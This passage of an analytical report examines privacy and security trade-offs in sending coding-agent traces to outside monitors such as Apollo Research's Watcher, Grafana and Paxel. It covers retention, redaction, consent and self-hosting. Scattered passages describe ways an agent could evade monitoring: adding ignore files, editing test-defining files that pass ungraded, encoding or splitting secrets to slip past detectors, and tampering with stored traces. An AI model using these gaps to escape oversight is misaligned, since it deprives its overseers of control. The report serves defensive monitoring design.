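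The copies also last for different lengths of time. *The AI Observability Leak*, a software engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, compares model providers that offer zero data retention with LangSmith's hosted service, which stores traces. A customer may negotiate for the model provider to store nothing, then send the same text to another company that stores it. According to the post, LangSmith keeps ordinary traces for 14 days and traces with user feedback for 400. If a user marks an answer about their mental health as unhelpful, that click could keep the conversation in storage for over a year longer.

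Sometimes data leaves the organisation without anyone deliberately deciding to send it. The same post describes a company where an engineer had connected an outside logging service during a hackathon. The service received medical summaries, payment keys and a confidential memo about an acquisition, although the company had no data-protection agreement with it. The post doesn't name the company, so nobody can check the story, but it is plausible because hosted tracing tools commonly record the whole request and response by default.

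Keeping traces longer gives thieves more to steal and makes it harder to delete one person's data on request. Skyflow says a company can't delete that data once the person's identity is spread through many copies. That is probably too strong, because a company with good records could search each copy. But the insurer would depend on the vendor knowing where all the copies were.

Retention promises are also hard to verify. In the Dragos experiment, computers at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the planted links from more than half of the requests sent to its models, including about two-thirds of the requests marked for zero retention or no data collection. That alone doesn't prove the laboratory stored the prompts, because a system could open a link while processing the request. But someone opened links months after the only request that contained them, which is hard to explain unless somebody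 kept the text.

### Reuse for training

A monitor vendor has good reason to want its customers' traces as training data. Serious misbehaviour by agents is rare in ordinary work, and real examples would help the vendor build a better monitor, which might also benefit the customer. But a model can memorise unusual strings from its training data and later repeat them, and the vendor can't delete one patient's data from a trained model the way it can delete a row from a database.

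There is less evidence of traces being used for training than of theft. Skyflow says that traces sometimes end up in training sets, but gives no example. The tianpan.co post notes that LangSmith promises not to train on customers' data, and describes retention, breaches and legal demands for access as more important risks. None of the incidents above involved a vendor that trained on traces. However, training is harder to detect than theft, because using a stolen password produces a login attempt that its owner can see. A customer would mostly have to rely on the contract's terms on reuse.

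### A monitor that watches employees

The insurer bought its monitor to watch an agent, but the trace also records the engineer's requests, the time of each one, and which of the agent's proposed commands the engineer approved or refused. A manager could use these records to work out who is slow, who takes risks and who asks basic questions.

Some products are already designed mainly to monitor employees. Akamai's *Real-Time AI Observability & GenAI Risk Detection* advertises real-time monitoring of the prompts that employees type into AI tools, including tools their employer hasn't approved. Its examples are innocent mistakes, such as an engineer pasting confidential code into a chatbot to meet a deadline. These leaks are a legitimate security concern, but an employer who buys such a product also gets a detailed record of what its staff ask. The product may differ from an agent monitor only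 in who is allowed to search the records and for what purpose.

Jenkins and colleagues, whose workshop warned about logs being put to new uses, suggest limiting access to incident records by role and separating routine data from evidence a regulator would need. Employment law may require something similar. Without such limits, the monitor could also become less effective, because an engineer who expects a manager to read every session might switch to a personal account that the monitor doesn't cover.

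### The risk of sending nothing

Keeping traces inside the organisation would avoid all these harms, but it has risks too. The theft at Together AI began when a coding agent exposed a credential. An outside monitor that looks for exposed credentials might have caught this, so sharing some of the agent's traces with it could have prevented a larger leak of customers' prompts.

Monitoring companies claim that such events are common. Techzine's *New AI runtime risks demand large-scale AI runtime telemetry* reports that Codenotary's product monitors more than three million agent interactions a day and that about 7% of them trigger an alert. Some alerts are for exposed passwords and health records, but others are for wasteful loops and excessive computing. Codenotary sells the product, and the 7% figure is for alerts, not confirmed problems. If the product's false-alarm rate were close to the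 5% in METR's experiments, most of the alerts would be false.

An organisation may also have good reason to monitor its agents without needing an outside monitor. The pre-release model involved in the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never meant to release. The incident supports monitoring agents even during testing, but OpenAI could have done that with its own monitor, without sharing any traces.

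Whether another organisation could do the same depends on how well it can run and protect a monitor. IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) describes unknown groups that search the internet for privately run language models with no login. They identify each model by asking it a harmless question, such as how many states the United States has. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute, which trains security staff, blames "haphazard deployment". In METR's similar March incident, a technically skilled person set up a private system and didn't realise that its login check had failed.

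A vendor can also repair its systems for all its customers at once. When LangChain fixed the flaw that Miggo found, its cloud customers didn't have to do anything, while those who ran LangSmith themselves had to install the update. But the flaw had also exposed all the cloud customers at once. A clinic with one part-time technician might still be safer with the vendor, because the clinic could easily leave an update uninstalled for months. A large insurer with its own security team would gain less from the vendor's expertise and would still share the risk of a break-in with every other customer.

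An outside copy can also protect the evidence from tampering by the agent. In October 2026, METR's *Updates* warned that AI systems could start to cover up their misbehaviour, and said that organisations should treat the tools that record agents as critical to security. If the insurer keeps its only copy of the traces on a system the agent can reach, the agent might be able to alter them. A copy held by the vendor would be harder to alter, although the insurer could get much of the same protection by storing the traces in a separate account that the agent cannot access.

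## What can be filtered out or left to consent before a trace is sent?

An organisation can give its monitor vendor less data by removing or disguising some of the text in each trace, or by excluding whole projects, sessions or people from monitoring.

A filter protects data only from whoever handles it afterwards, so it matters where the filter runs. Dao's *Why it's safe to send agent traces* describes how Amplitude, an analytics company, filters traces inside the customer's own software before they leave. Sentry, which sells tools for finding software faults, filters on its own servers, after the original text has crossed the trust boundary, according to its *Data Privacy*. The filter described in Apollo Research's *Security*, which covers the self-hosted version of Watcher, runs later still. Watcher records any secrets the agent encountered along with the rest of the session, and blanks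 out credentials when it sends an alert to Slack.

### The insurer's trace after each filter

The table applies each method to the session in which the insurer's agent read a claims log, printed a database password and changed a live setting.

| Method | What it removes | What the vendor still gets |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | All the text | The tools used, the times, the model and usually the engineer's account |
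| Fixed patterns | Email addresses, card numbers and other values with a standard format | Patients' names and treatments; the supplier's code; probably the password |
| A model that detects personal data | Most of the patients' names, and perhaps their membership numbers | The names it misses; the supplier's code; the names of internal systems |
| Consistent placeholders | Whatever the detector finds | Whatever the detector misses, and which mentions concern the same patient |
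| Excluding the project | The whole conversation | At most, a record that certain calls took place |

Amplitude's metadata-only mode sends the amount of text processed, the response times, the model and the cost. Dao recommends it for regulated or sensitive work, which would include the insurer's. But metadata doesn't show whether a change was unauthorised, so the insurer would lose most of the benefit it wanted from an outside monitor.

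Pattern matching looks for text in a known format, such as sixteen digits that form a valid card number. In AI conversations, Sentry removes email addresses, card numbers, international bank account numbers, US social security numbers and bearer tokens (strings that prove a program has permission to use a service). It applies fewer rules to these conversations than to other data so that they stay readable. The rules don't cover the insurer's database password or patients' names. The insurer could add a rule for membership numbers, because it knows their format, but a password can look like any other word.

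Even a good pattern fails if the filter doesn't apply it to every field that contains the sensitive text. Anthropic warns that when a company chooses to export prompts from Claude Code, each prompt event contains the text in two separate fields, so a filter that deletes only one of them leaves the whole prompt in the other.

Names have no fixed format, so finding them takes a model that uses the surrounding words, for example to distinguish a patient called Grace from a "grace period". The insurer would have to run this model on its own systems, since otherwise it would be sending patients' details to another company before they were hidden. The model detects only personal data, so it would leave in the supplier's source code and the engineer's remark that Tuesday's release may be to blame.

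If each person has their own placeholder throughout a trace, a monitor can tell which mentions refer to the same person. Amplitude instead replaces every email address with "[email]". If the insurer's agent sent one patient's refusal letter to another patient, a monitor would see "[email]" in both the claim and the letter, and couldn't tell that the addresses were different. Numbered placeholders would show that a letter about patient 12 had gone to patient 31. The insurer would keep the list matching numbers to patients, so its staff could look them up if the monitor raised an alarm.

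Some systems create placeholders by hashing, which always turns the same value into the same code and is hard to reverse. Hashing protects short values poorly, because someone can hash guesses until one matches. Anthropic exports a hash of a company's central Claude Code settings only if the company opts in, because a short settings file could be recovered this way. An eight-digit membership number has only 100 million possible values, so a vendor could try them all. The insurer could prevent this by mixing a secret key into the hash or by using random numbers instead.

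Whoever replaces names with placeholders also has to decide how long each placeholder lasts. If patient 12 keeps the same number for a year, a monitor can notice an agent repeatedly returning to that patient's file. But the vendor also collects a year of the patient's treatments and dates, which might identify the patient even without a name.

### How often detectors are wrong

A buyer needs to know any detector's recall, which is the share of sensitive values it finds, and its precision, which is the share of its removals that were sensitive. Dao and Sentry list the kinds of values their filters remove but give neither figure.

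Recall has to be very high to protect a long log. Suppose the insurer's log names 300 patients and the detector has a 99% chance of finding each name. It would miss three names on average, and the chance of removing every name would be only about 5%. With 99.9% recall, that chance would rise to about 74%. The 5% and 74% figures assume that misses are independent, which they probably aren't. A detector that often misses names from one language would tend to expose the same patients every time.

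A filter with low precision also removes harmless text that the monitor needs. Only a minority of the credential-like strings that Khan and K S found in coding sessions were high-confidence matches. The others weren't necessarily harmless, but a filter broad enough to remove them all would probably also have removed file names, identifiers and other ordinary parts of the code.

Error rates also depend on the text. A rate measured on customer emails may be a poor guide to the rate on a claims log or a program's debugging output. The insurer could measure its own rate by planting invented patients and passwords in a few hundred old sessions and counting how many the filter missed.

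### What the software sends by default

Many companies never change default settings, so the defaults largely determine what vendors receive. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises recording tools not to capture a model's instructions, user messages, model outputs, or tool inputs and results unless the user opts in. Its reasons include storage costs, regulation and the need to control access to user data separately from access to operational records. For live systems that handle sensitive data, it recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it in the record. OpenTelemetry has since moved these conventions to their own repository. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, says content capture is still opt-in there.

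Toolmakers are free to ignore this advice. Traceloop's *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation*, an add-on that uses OpenTelemetry's own format, logs prompts and answers by default to make faults easier to find. It works with the OpenAI Agents SDK, a kit for building agents. According to the kit's code on GitHub, its traces also include potentially sensitive data, such as the inputs and outputs of tool calls, unless a developer turns this off.

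| Software | Does it send content by default? | How a customer can change this |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's conventions | No | Opt in |
| Claude Code's telemetry | No. Export is off, and once on it gives the length of prompts and replies instead of their text | Separate switches for prompts, replies, tool inputs and tool results |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | One setting, in the code or on the machine |
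| Sentry | Yes | Turn off inputs, outputs or both |
| Amplitude | Yes, after redaction | Choose metadata only, or send summaries from the customer's own evaluations |
| Watcher | Yes, once the engineer has installed it and signed in | Exclude a folder or switch off monitoring for an agent |

Defaults can also change. Before version 3.0 of its kit for Python, Sentry treated prompts and responses as personal data and left them out unless the customer asked for them. It now includes them by default, so a company that upgraded without checking its configuration could start sending text it had previously kept to itself. Sentry's automatic scrubbing no longer skips the AI fields altogether, but under the old default most customers would not have sent any prompts or responses that needed scrubbing.

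Claude Code's defaults are the most cautious of the products in the table, but they are easy to misread. If an administrator turns on the export of prompts and leaves the setting for replies unset, Claude Code exports the replies too. It does not let a shared code project turn on capture or choose where the data goes. Otherwise, someone who could edit the project's settings file could send other engineers' sessions to their own server.

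These switches control only one of the ways data leaves the machine. Watcher gets its data through hooks, so an insurer that had never turned on Claude Code's telemetry could still be sending whole sessions to Watcher. A developer described a similar problem in *Sensitive data in logs*, a post on OpenAI's forum. Turning off tracing in the Agents SDK removed the developer's calls from OpenAI's trace records, but the sensitive content still appeared in a separate set of logs on the same dashboard. This is only one person's report, but it is a good reason to test a new system by entering an invented patient and searching every outside service for the name.

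### Who opts in

A vendor may call its monitor "opt-in" because the insurer's management chose to buy it. An administrator may separately choose to capture content, and an engineer may be able to agree to the monitoring or exclude a session. The manager knows the contract and the administrator knows the settings, but only the engineer is likely to know what a particular session contains, and may find out only after the agent has opened the file.

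Engineers can switch off Watcher's monitoring of Claude Code, Codex or GitHub's Copilot unless an administrator has locked the setting, according to *Client*, Apollo Research's guide to the program on each engineer's machine. The installer asks for consent before it changes Codex's configuration file, but adds its hooks to Claude Code without asking. If the insurer's IT department installs the program, the engineer may never make a real choice about recording.

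An engineer's consent also means little if the employer sets the policy. Someone who needs a coding agent to keep up with colleagues can't easily refuse the monitor that comes with it, and may worry that refusing will look suspicious. That worry would be reasonable with Watcher, which files its records of excluded calls under the engineer's account. An insurer that requires monitoring should probably tell its staff so and limit what managers can do with the records, rather than ask for consent that staff don't feel free to refuse.

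The engineer can't consent for the patients or the supplier. They need protection that works whatever the engineer chooses, such as a filter that applies to every session. Watcher also offers an optional control on who can read the data after it is collected. According to Apollo Research's *Hand more work to AI agents, securely*, a security team can see flagged actions and the reasons for them, but needs an approved access request to open a full transcript.

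### Watcher's ignore file

An engineer can exclude a folder by placing a file named .watcher-ignore in it. Watcher keeps a short record of each Claude Code or Codex call it observed there but did not grade. According to Apollo Research, this record contains the tool's name, identifiers for the session and the call, the agent, the time and the reason Watcher didn't grade the call. It leaves out the input, the output and the folder.

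If an ignore file had covered the insurer's session, the security team could see that an engineer's agent had read something, run a command and edited something, and that an ignore file had excluded the details. No patient names or passwords would reach the monitor. The team could notice that one account suddenly had ten times as many excluded calls, but it couldn't reconstruct any of them from these records.

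Excluding a session turns off protection as well as recording. Apollo Research notes that an excluded session falls back on Claude Code's own permission rules, so Watcher wouldn't block a dangerous command there. This is a serious drawback for a folder full of patient data. It would be safer to stop only the upload and keep simple blocking rules running on the engineer's machine.

An ignore file may also cover less than an engineer expects. Watcher decides what to exclude by the session's working folder, so an agent started elsewhere could presumably open the claims log and have its contents recorded as usual. If someone removes the ignore file and the session becomes active again, Watcher may also upload the work it had excluded.

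Excluding a folder from the trace doesn't stop the agent from reading everything in it and sending it to the model provider. Docker's *Ignoring files* describes a stricter design, in which a file called .agentsignore lists content that the agent should not have at all. Docker hides that file too, because the agent could use the list to find the content. The insurer could use this design to keep an agent away from files it never needs, but not from the claims log, which the agent had to read to do its job.

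### Gaps in optional coverage

People will tend to exclude their most sensitive projects, where an agent could also do the most damage. Even if the insurer monitored 95% of its sessions, it might learn little about the other 5%. An engineer could also exclude a session to hide something, and an agent able to create files might do the same. Watcher's built-in rules prompt a person to approve an agent's direct edits to its hooks and settings. The insurer should test whether these rules also stop an agent from adding an ignore file.

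Excluded calls could make a dashboard look better than it should. Apollo Research reduces this risk by not counting them towards the all-clear on Watcher's dashboard. The all-clear appears only if Watcher evaluated at least one call in the period, so a team with one evaluated call and a thousand excluded ones might still see it.

Administrators can find machines that Watcher doesn't fully cover by turning on an inventory of the coding agents in use, which Apollo Research still labels an early version. Watcher's client also reports every 15 minutes on whether monitoring is working. These reports contain no prompts or file names, but they include when the machine last started and, on Apple computers, when it went to sleep. To close a gap in its monitoring of agents, the insurer would therefore collect data that roughly shows when its engineers were at work.

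### Can a monitor judge what it can't read?

The main objection to masking is that it can destroy evidence. Suppose the insurer's agent, while asking the supplier for help, pastes the database password into the supplier's support form. If the filter replaces every secret with "[REDACTED]", the monitor sees only that the agent sent the supplier a hidden value. It can't tell whether that value was the insurer's normal login for the support site or the password to every patient's records.

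Filtering can also hide where data was sent. By default, Amplitude masks IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on a network. If an agent copied the claims log to an unknown server, the monitor would see "[ip_address]" whether the server belonged to the insurer or to a thief.

Dao claims that masking personal data does not affect Amplitude's evaluations, which rely on the structure of a session and the fields that the customer permits. This is plausible for some evaluations, since a monitor usually doesn't need a customer's phone number to tell that an agent failed to finish a task. But Amplitude also looks for data leaks, and a monitor may need the masked value to recognize one. Dao gives no measurements, and Amplitude has a commercial reason to tell customers that masking does not weaken its evaluations.

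Better placeholders solve part of the problem. If the filter wrote "database password 1" wherever that password appeared, the monitor could follow it from the diagnostic script's output to the support form. Labels for destinations could likewise distinguish the insurer's own servers, the supplier's and unknown ones. With both kinds of label, the monitor could recognise the leak without receiving the password. But the labels depend on what each value is for, which can't be determined by matching general patterns. The insurer would have to supply a list of its systems and credentials and keep it up to date.

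The insurer could also check the original text on its own systems before masking it. A small program could compare everything the agent sends out with the insurer's current passwords and block any match immediately. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a more general tool of this kind. A language model first turns an agent's written privacy policy into precise rules, with several models voting on the interpretation. A detector on the user's machine then examines the data that flows in and out, and the tool checks each flow against the rules. The paper reports that many agents, including ones based on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, would pass social security numbers to outside tools, and that AUDAGENT blocked these transfers.

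A local check gives the monitor a result, such as "this request contained a live password", instead of the raw text. The vendor must trust that the insurer's program works, and the program can detect only the problems someone thought to check for. If an agent invented several claims to replace ones it had deleted, a check for passwords would find nothing, and the masked trace might show only ordinary-looking claims with numbered patients. To catch this, the insurer would need another check that compared the claims with its original records.

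Local processing can also expose private data through the results it sends. Paxel, a tool from the start-up investor Y Combinator, analyses coding sessions. According to Y Combinator's *How we handle your data*, it reads the full transcripts on the user's machine, then uploads a summary of about 2,000 characters per session, along with file paths and shortened commands. A shortened command might still contain a password typed near its start.

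An agent trying to get data out may defeat the detector too, for example by splitting a password in two or encoding it so that it no longer looks like a password. The filter would then leave it in the trace, and the check for passwords would miss it. The monitor might still notice that the agent had encoded something for no obvious reason, but only if the filter left enough of the command to read.

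The insurer can test how much evidence its filter removes by running the monitor twice on the same sessions, once with the original text and once with the masked text. It should run the test on its own systems, include planted leaks and unauthorised changes, and compare the catch rates at the same false-alarm rate. If the monitor misses a password leak only in the masked text, the insurer can add a more specific label or a local check for such leaks.

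## What changes when the monitor runs on the organisation's own systems?

An organisation that doesn't want to rely on filters can keep its traces in-house and run the vendor's software on machines it controls. A break-in at the vendor would then expose none of the organisation's sessions. But the monitor still needs a grading model, and unless the organisation runs that model too, it has to send parts of its traces to the company that does.

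### Where a monitor can run

A vendor-hosted monitor is the quickest to set up. According to Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve*, the standard installer connects an engineer's machine to Apollo's cloud, which grades the sessions and keeps their history. A self-hosted customer runs the server itself, and its engineers' machines send their sessions there. In a split arrangement, the vendor runs controls such as sign-in and settings while the customer holds the data. A vendor can also supply a program that analyses traces on the engineer's machine and sends back only the results. An organisation can also run everything on a network with no internet connection, but it must then supply its own grading model.

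| Arrangement | Who stores the insurer's session | Who outside the insurer can read some or all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted | The vendor | The vendor, its cloud host and the grading model's provider |
| Self-hosted, with commercial grading models | The insurer | The providers of those models |
| Self-hosted, with the insurer's own grading models | The insurer | Nobody, if alerts also stay inside |
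| Split | The insurer | The grading model's provider, and the vendor if its controls can open the insurer's system |
| On the engineer's machine | The engineer's machine; the vendor keeps the results | The vendor, through the results; a model provider, if the program uses a commercial model |
| Cut off from the internet | The insurer | Nobody |

The provider of the agent's own model may also be able to read the session, unless the insurer runs that model too. So may the cloud host, if the insurer rents its servers and their hardware doesn't prevent it.

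Watcher offers a limited version of the split arrangement. Apollo Research's setup guide, *Watcher Self-Host*, describes two ways to handle sign-in. In one, Apollo manages it through WorkOS, a login provider, while the sessions stay on the customer's server. WorkOS also supplies each person's role to Watcher, so someone who controlled that login service could presumably make themselves an administrator of the insurer's monitor and read its traces, if they could reach the server. The insurer can reduce this risk by accepting connections only from its own network, or avoid it by handling sign-in itself.

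### The insurer's session in a self-hosted Watcher

When Apollo Research introduced Watcher in February 2026, it said customers could run the monitor locally, on their own premises or in the cloud, "ensuring sensitive agent logs never leave your control". According to its security guide for self-hosted customers, the software sends Apollo no usage statistics, error reports or other telemetry, and the engineers' machines send session data only to the customer's server. But that server sends prompts, agent output and tool results to model providers for grading. The customer chooses the providers and is responsible for the accounts and data-processing terms.

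The February claim is defensible if "control" means that the insurer chooses the model providers and signs contracts with them. If the insurer took "control" to mean that its logs would stay on its own systems, it would be wrong about the configuration Apollo recommends.

That configuration now uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas an earlier one used models from Anthropic and Google. If the insurer's engineers use Claude Code, Anthropic already receives whatever the agent reads, so the monitor adds OpenAI as a recipient. If they use Codex, it adds Anthropic.

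With Claude Code and Watcher's default models, the insurer's session would go roughly like this:

1. The agent opens the claims log. Watcher approves the read without grading it, and the patients' details go into the insurer's own database with the rest of the session.
2. The agent runs the diagnostic script. The insurer's server asks GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, to score the command. OpenAI receives the engineer's messages, including the remark about Tuesday's release, and the agent's earlier tool calls. The model approves the command. The script prints the password, which also goes into the insurer's database.
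3. The agent tries to change the live setting. GPT-6 Luna doesn't approve this, so the server asks Claude Opus 4.7, at Anthropic. Suppose that model scores the change 7 out of 10 because nobody asked for it. Watcher holds the command, asks the engineer, and alerts the security team in Slack if the insurer has set that up.
4. Once the session has been quiet for an hour, GPT-6.1 Terra, another OpenAI model, gives it a more thorough security check called a Deep Review. Watcher orders one automatically if a call has scored 7 or more at the second grading stage.

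The patients' names probably stay inside the organisation during the first three steps. According to Apollo Research's *Organization settings*, the model that grades a live command reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls with their inputs, but not the tools' output. Apollo Research recommends leaving the output out to reduce cost and speed up grading, because it makes up most of the text. The added privacy for patients is a side effect. Apollo Research reports that this reduces accuracy only slightly, but gives no figures.

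The security guide nonetheless lists tool results among the content that grading sends to providers, presumably because a Deep Review reads them. If so, the claims log and the password reach OpenAI in the fourth step, and only because the monitor had already detected a problem.

This design also affects what Watcher can detect. The password appeared in the script's output, so neither live grading model received it. If the agent had printed the password and stopped there, no high score would have triggered a Deep Review, and the leak could have gone unnoticed.

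### What happens to 10,000 tool calls

Apollo Research has published the share of calls that each stage of Watcher handles in its own internal use. Applied to 10,000 tool calls, the rates give these numbers:

| Stage | Calls | Who receives the request, with the default models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules settle the call | About 5,500 | Nobody outside |
| The first grading model scores it | About 4,500 | OpenAI |
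| The first model passes it to a stronger one | About 600 of those | Anthropic as well |
| Watcher blocks it or asks the engineer | Fewer than 10 of those | The engineer, and possibly a Slack channel |

Apollo gives the first figure as 55% of actions, the third as about 6% of all actions, and the last as under 1 in 1,000. The second is what remains after the rules. Apollo measured these rates on the work of an AI research company, using an older version of the first grading model. An insurer whose agents often touch live systems would probably send more calls to the stronger model.

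An outsider can still see the 5,500 calls that rules settle, because when Watcher sends a call to a grading model, it includes the earlier part of the conversation as context. If an agent makes 20 calls and rules settle the first 19, the request to grade the last one can contain the inputs of all the others. Fixed rules therefore save a lot of money and waiting time, but they do much less to keep text inside the organisation. The insurer could ask for a version that sends less context, but Apollo found that showing the monitor more of the session almost always improved its performance.

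Other reviews read the session as a whole. According to Apollo Research's *Blocking and trailing review*, a grading model gives every session a title and a short summary. Most summaries reuse text that Watcher has already sent for grading. But if rules have settled every call so far, Watcher writes the first summary from the stored transcript 15 minutes after the session starts. Once a session has been idle for 12 hours, Watcher also writes a new summary if the last one missed the ending. So a session's transcript can be sent to OpenAI even if none of its calls were graded.

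The insurer could prevent this by not running the component that schedules these reviews, but it would then also lose the automatic Deep Reviews, which look for problems that are only visible over a whole session.

Fixed rules can also approve something harmful. By default, Watcher approves common test and build commands and edits to ordinary source files without grading them. Apollo Research warns that an agent can edit a file that determines what a test command does and then run the command, without either call being graded. An administrator can send these commands to the grading model instead, which closes part of the gap but sends more text outside the insurer's systems.

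### What remains after deletion

Watcher keeps session content indefinitely unless an administrator sets a limit, which can be from 7 to 365 days after the session's last activity. An administrator can also delete the content of a single session. Both methods remove the messages, tool inputs and tool results from the active database.

According to Apollo Research, the grades for the session as a whole survive, with their written explanations and summaries, as do the titles and text of notifications. The notifications are stored in their original form, without the redaction that Watcher applies before sending them to Slack. If a Deep Review's explanation of its score named a patient whose refused claim the agent had used as an example, the insurer could delete the claims log and still have that patient's name and refusal in the explanation.

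Deleting messages from the database doesn't remove them from backups or from the files on an engineer's machine. If that machine later uploads the full session again, the deleted messages can return to the database. Uninstalling Watcher leaves its local files on the machine and prints a reminder to remove them by hand.

Another kind of leftover data is harder to notice. Sometimes Watcher stores a grade for a tool call but never receives the record of its decision on that call. The grade contains the messages that Watcher sent to the grading model, and deleting the session doesn't always remove it. If the insurer sets no retention limit, these grades can stay forever. Apollo estimates that in a busy organisation they can add several gigabytes each week.

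If the insurer hosts the monitor itself, it can delete all of this because it owns the database and the backups. If a vendor hosts the monitor, the insurer would have to ask the vendor to do it. But the insurer has to find the leftover data first, and a setting labelled "Scrub inactive sessions" could easily lead an administrator to think that nothing remains.

### Who inside the organisation can read the sessions

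By default, Watcher's administrators can read everyone's sessions in full. The insurer can require them to request access, but according to Apollo Research's *Analyzer*, people who review requests may approve their own, and an approval gives eight hours of access to a session. Anyone with permission to change the organisation's settings can also turn this requirement off. Even while it is on, administrators can read the inputs and results of individual flagged calls.

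A log of who read whose session makes up for some of this. It is on by default and records each time someone opens another person's session, searches the session list, approves an access request or changes the organisation's settings. Each entry includes the reader's email address, which session it was, and whether the reader relied on a standing permission or an approved request, but none of the session's text. If a manager at the insurer opened one engineer's sessions every Friday, the log would show this.

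The log helps only if it exists and somebody checks it. Apollo Research's *Operations* explains how to turn it off with one server setting. If Watcher fails to write an entry, it still lets the person read the session. The insurer should therefore copy the log regularly to a system that the monitor's administrators can't change.

Slack alerts bypass these permissions, because Watcher doesn't check whether the members of the Slack channel are allowed to read the session. By default, an alert about a flagged command includes the command with its inputs and the folder in which the agent was working. An alert about a whole session includes a summary of it. Watcher removes credentials in common formats, but a password in an unusual format can get through. Slack is also another company, so an insurer that hosts Watcher itself but turns on these alerts is again sending parts of its sessions outside.

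A setting called "Findings and aggregates only" leaves out the summaries and raw commands. The findings can still quote the transcript, so Apollo Research also advises customers to restrict who can join the Slack channel. The insurer could go further by leaving Slack alerts off and having its security team check the dashboard, but the team would then react more slowly.

### Running the grading model locally

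To keep the session text on its own systems, the insurer has to replace the commercial grading models with ones it runs itself. These would normally be open-weight models, which anyone can download. Apollo Research offers to integrate self-hosted models for its enterprise customers, but it doesn't recommend substitutes in its security guide and warns that they may make the monitor perform worse.

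A cheaper model may make the monitor less accurate. In Apollo's own tests, Watcher's default configuration caught 92.9% of serious failures that Apollo had planted in real coding sessions, while a cheaper configuration called Lite caught 88.4%. Lite uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of Claude Opus 4.7 for the final decision, but it also passes fewer calls to that stage, so the weaker model may explain only part of the difference. Both configurations use commercial models, so these results don't show how well an open-weight model would do. Aether's experiments suggest some loss of accuracy, because smaller monitor models were more easily misled by an agent's reasoning.

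A weak grading model may not follow the format that Watcher expects, and Apollo Research warns that it would then produce only errors. The insurer would notice this within minutes, because by default Watcher prompts the engineer whenever grading fails. A model that follows the format but gives a dangerous command a low score is much harder to notice. To find out how often that happens, the insurer would have to plant failures in its own sessions and compare the local model with a commercial one.

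The insurer could also run only the first grading model locally and keep a commercial model for the final decision. At Apollo's rates, an outside provider would then receive about 600 requests for every 10,000 calls, instead of about 4,500. The first stage can only approve a call or pass it on, so a modest model might be good enough if it passed on anything doubtful. But any call it wrongly approved would never reach the stronger model.

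The local model would also need to be fast. If the first model exceeds a short time limit, Watcher stops waiting and asks the second, so a slow local model could cause the insurer to send out most of the text it was trying to keep in-house. The insurer would also have to move the summaries and Deep Reviews to local models, or these would continue to send sessions to OpenAI.

An installation cut off from the internet can't fall back on a commercial model. Apollo Research lets these customers load Watcher from an internal store, so installing it is manageable. But without a local grading model, every call that the rules didn't settle would fail grading. The engineer would then have to answer about 4,500 questions per 10,000 calls, compared with fewer than 10 normally, and would probably start approving everything.

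An organisation on a closed network must already run a model for the agent, and it might use that model as the monitor too. This would save money, but the organisation would lose the advantage Apollo claims for mixing models from different companies, because the monitor could share the agent's blind spots.

### Analysis on the engineer's machine

Some checks, such as Watcher's fixed rules, need no language model and can run entirely on the engineer's machine. Watcher's rules still block commands in folders that an ignore file excludes from grading and upload. The agent's own permission rules decide only the calls that Watcher's rules leave undecided. Fixed rules can detect a command that deletes a database, but not one that is dangerous only because the engineer didn't ask for it.

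To make that kind of judgement, a program on the engineer's machine usually has to call a model running elsewhere. Paxel, Y Combinator's tool for analysing coding sessions, works this way. It scores how well people direct their agents and isn't a security monitor, but its privacy page shows in detail what can leave the machine in such a setup.

Y Combinator states that the raw conversation history and full tool outputs don't leave the machine. However, Paxel uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI to write the summaries, and sends them condensed excerpts of the conversation through Y Combinator's servers. Cloudflare, which carries the traffic, can read these requests in transit. Y Combinator stores the requests and the models' answers, and normally deletes them about 48 hours after it verifies the upload.

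The results also include some of the original text: the first 200 characters of each session's opening prompt, quotations from the engineer's prompts, and up to eight messages in which the engineer sounded frustrated. At the insurer, those first 200 characters might well include the remark about Tuesday's release. Paxel removes credentials in dozens of known formats before sending anything, but none of the listed patterns would match a patient's name. Y Combinator's approved administrators can open every upload.

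A vendor could design a local monitor that sends much less, for example only a score and the type of problem. To investigate, the insurer would then have to go back to the engineer's machine for the evidence. An agent with access to that machine might have changed the evidence by then.

### How a hosted service can receive less

Grafana Labs' agent-monitoring service runs in Grafana's cloud, but by default it would receive less of the insurer's session than OpenAI receives from a self-hosted Watcher. Its ready-made integrations for Claude Code, Codex and other coding agents capture only the model, the amount of text it processed, the names of the tools and the timing. The service receives none of the conversation unless the customer opts in.

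| | Watcher, self-hosted | Grafana, hosted | Paxel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores by default | The full session | Metadata about the session | Scores, summaries and excerpts |
| Where | The customer's server | Grafana's cloud, in the region of the customer's account | Y Combinator's cloud |
| What a grading model receives | Parts of the session, and possibly all of it in a Deep Review | Whatever content the customer captures and asks it to score | Condensed excerpts |
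| How long it keeps the data | Indefinitely, or 7 to 365 days if the customer chooses | 30 days, or between 14 days and a year on request | Indefinitely, unless the user deletes the results |

To have a grading model judge whether its agent had gone beyond the engineer's request, the insurer would have to capture the conversation. Grafana would then store the text and pass it to a model provider.

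Grafana at least limits where this happens for some customers. For customers in the European Union, it stores the data and runs its own grading within the European Economic Area. It keeps American customers' grading in the Americas. For customers elsewhere, grading may happen outside their region. A self-hosted Watcher customer signs up with the model providers itself, so it has more freedom but has to arrange any regional limit itself.

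An earlier version of the same guide also covered self-hosted installations. Grafana Labs left storage and retention to the customer but noted that the grading model's provider would handle the content under its own terms. Self-hosted Watcher customers are in essentially the same position, so Watcher is not unusual in this respect.

### The work of running it

Apollo Research supplies self-hosted customers with the software and instructions. The customer provides the server, network, encryption certificate, database and accounts with the model providers, and is responsible for keeping it all running. Apollo suggests a server with four processors and 8 gigabytes of memory, which is small, so most of the expense is likely to be staff time unless the insurer also buys hardware for local grading models.

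Watcher doesn't schedule its own backups, so the insurer has to set them up, protect them as carefully as the live database, and test whether it can restore from them. The insurer must also stop the access log and the leftover grades from filling the disk.

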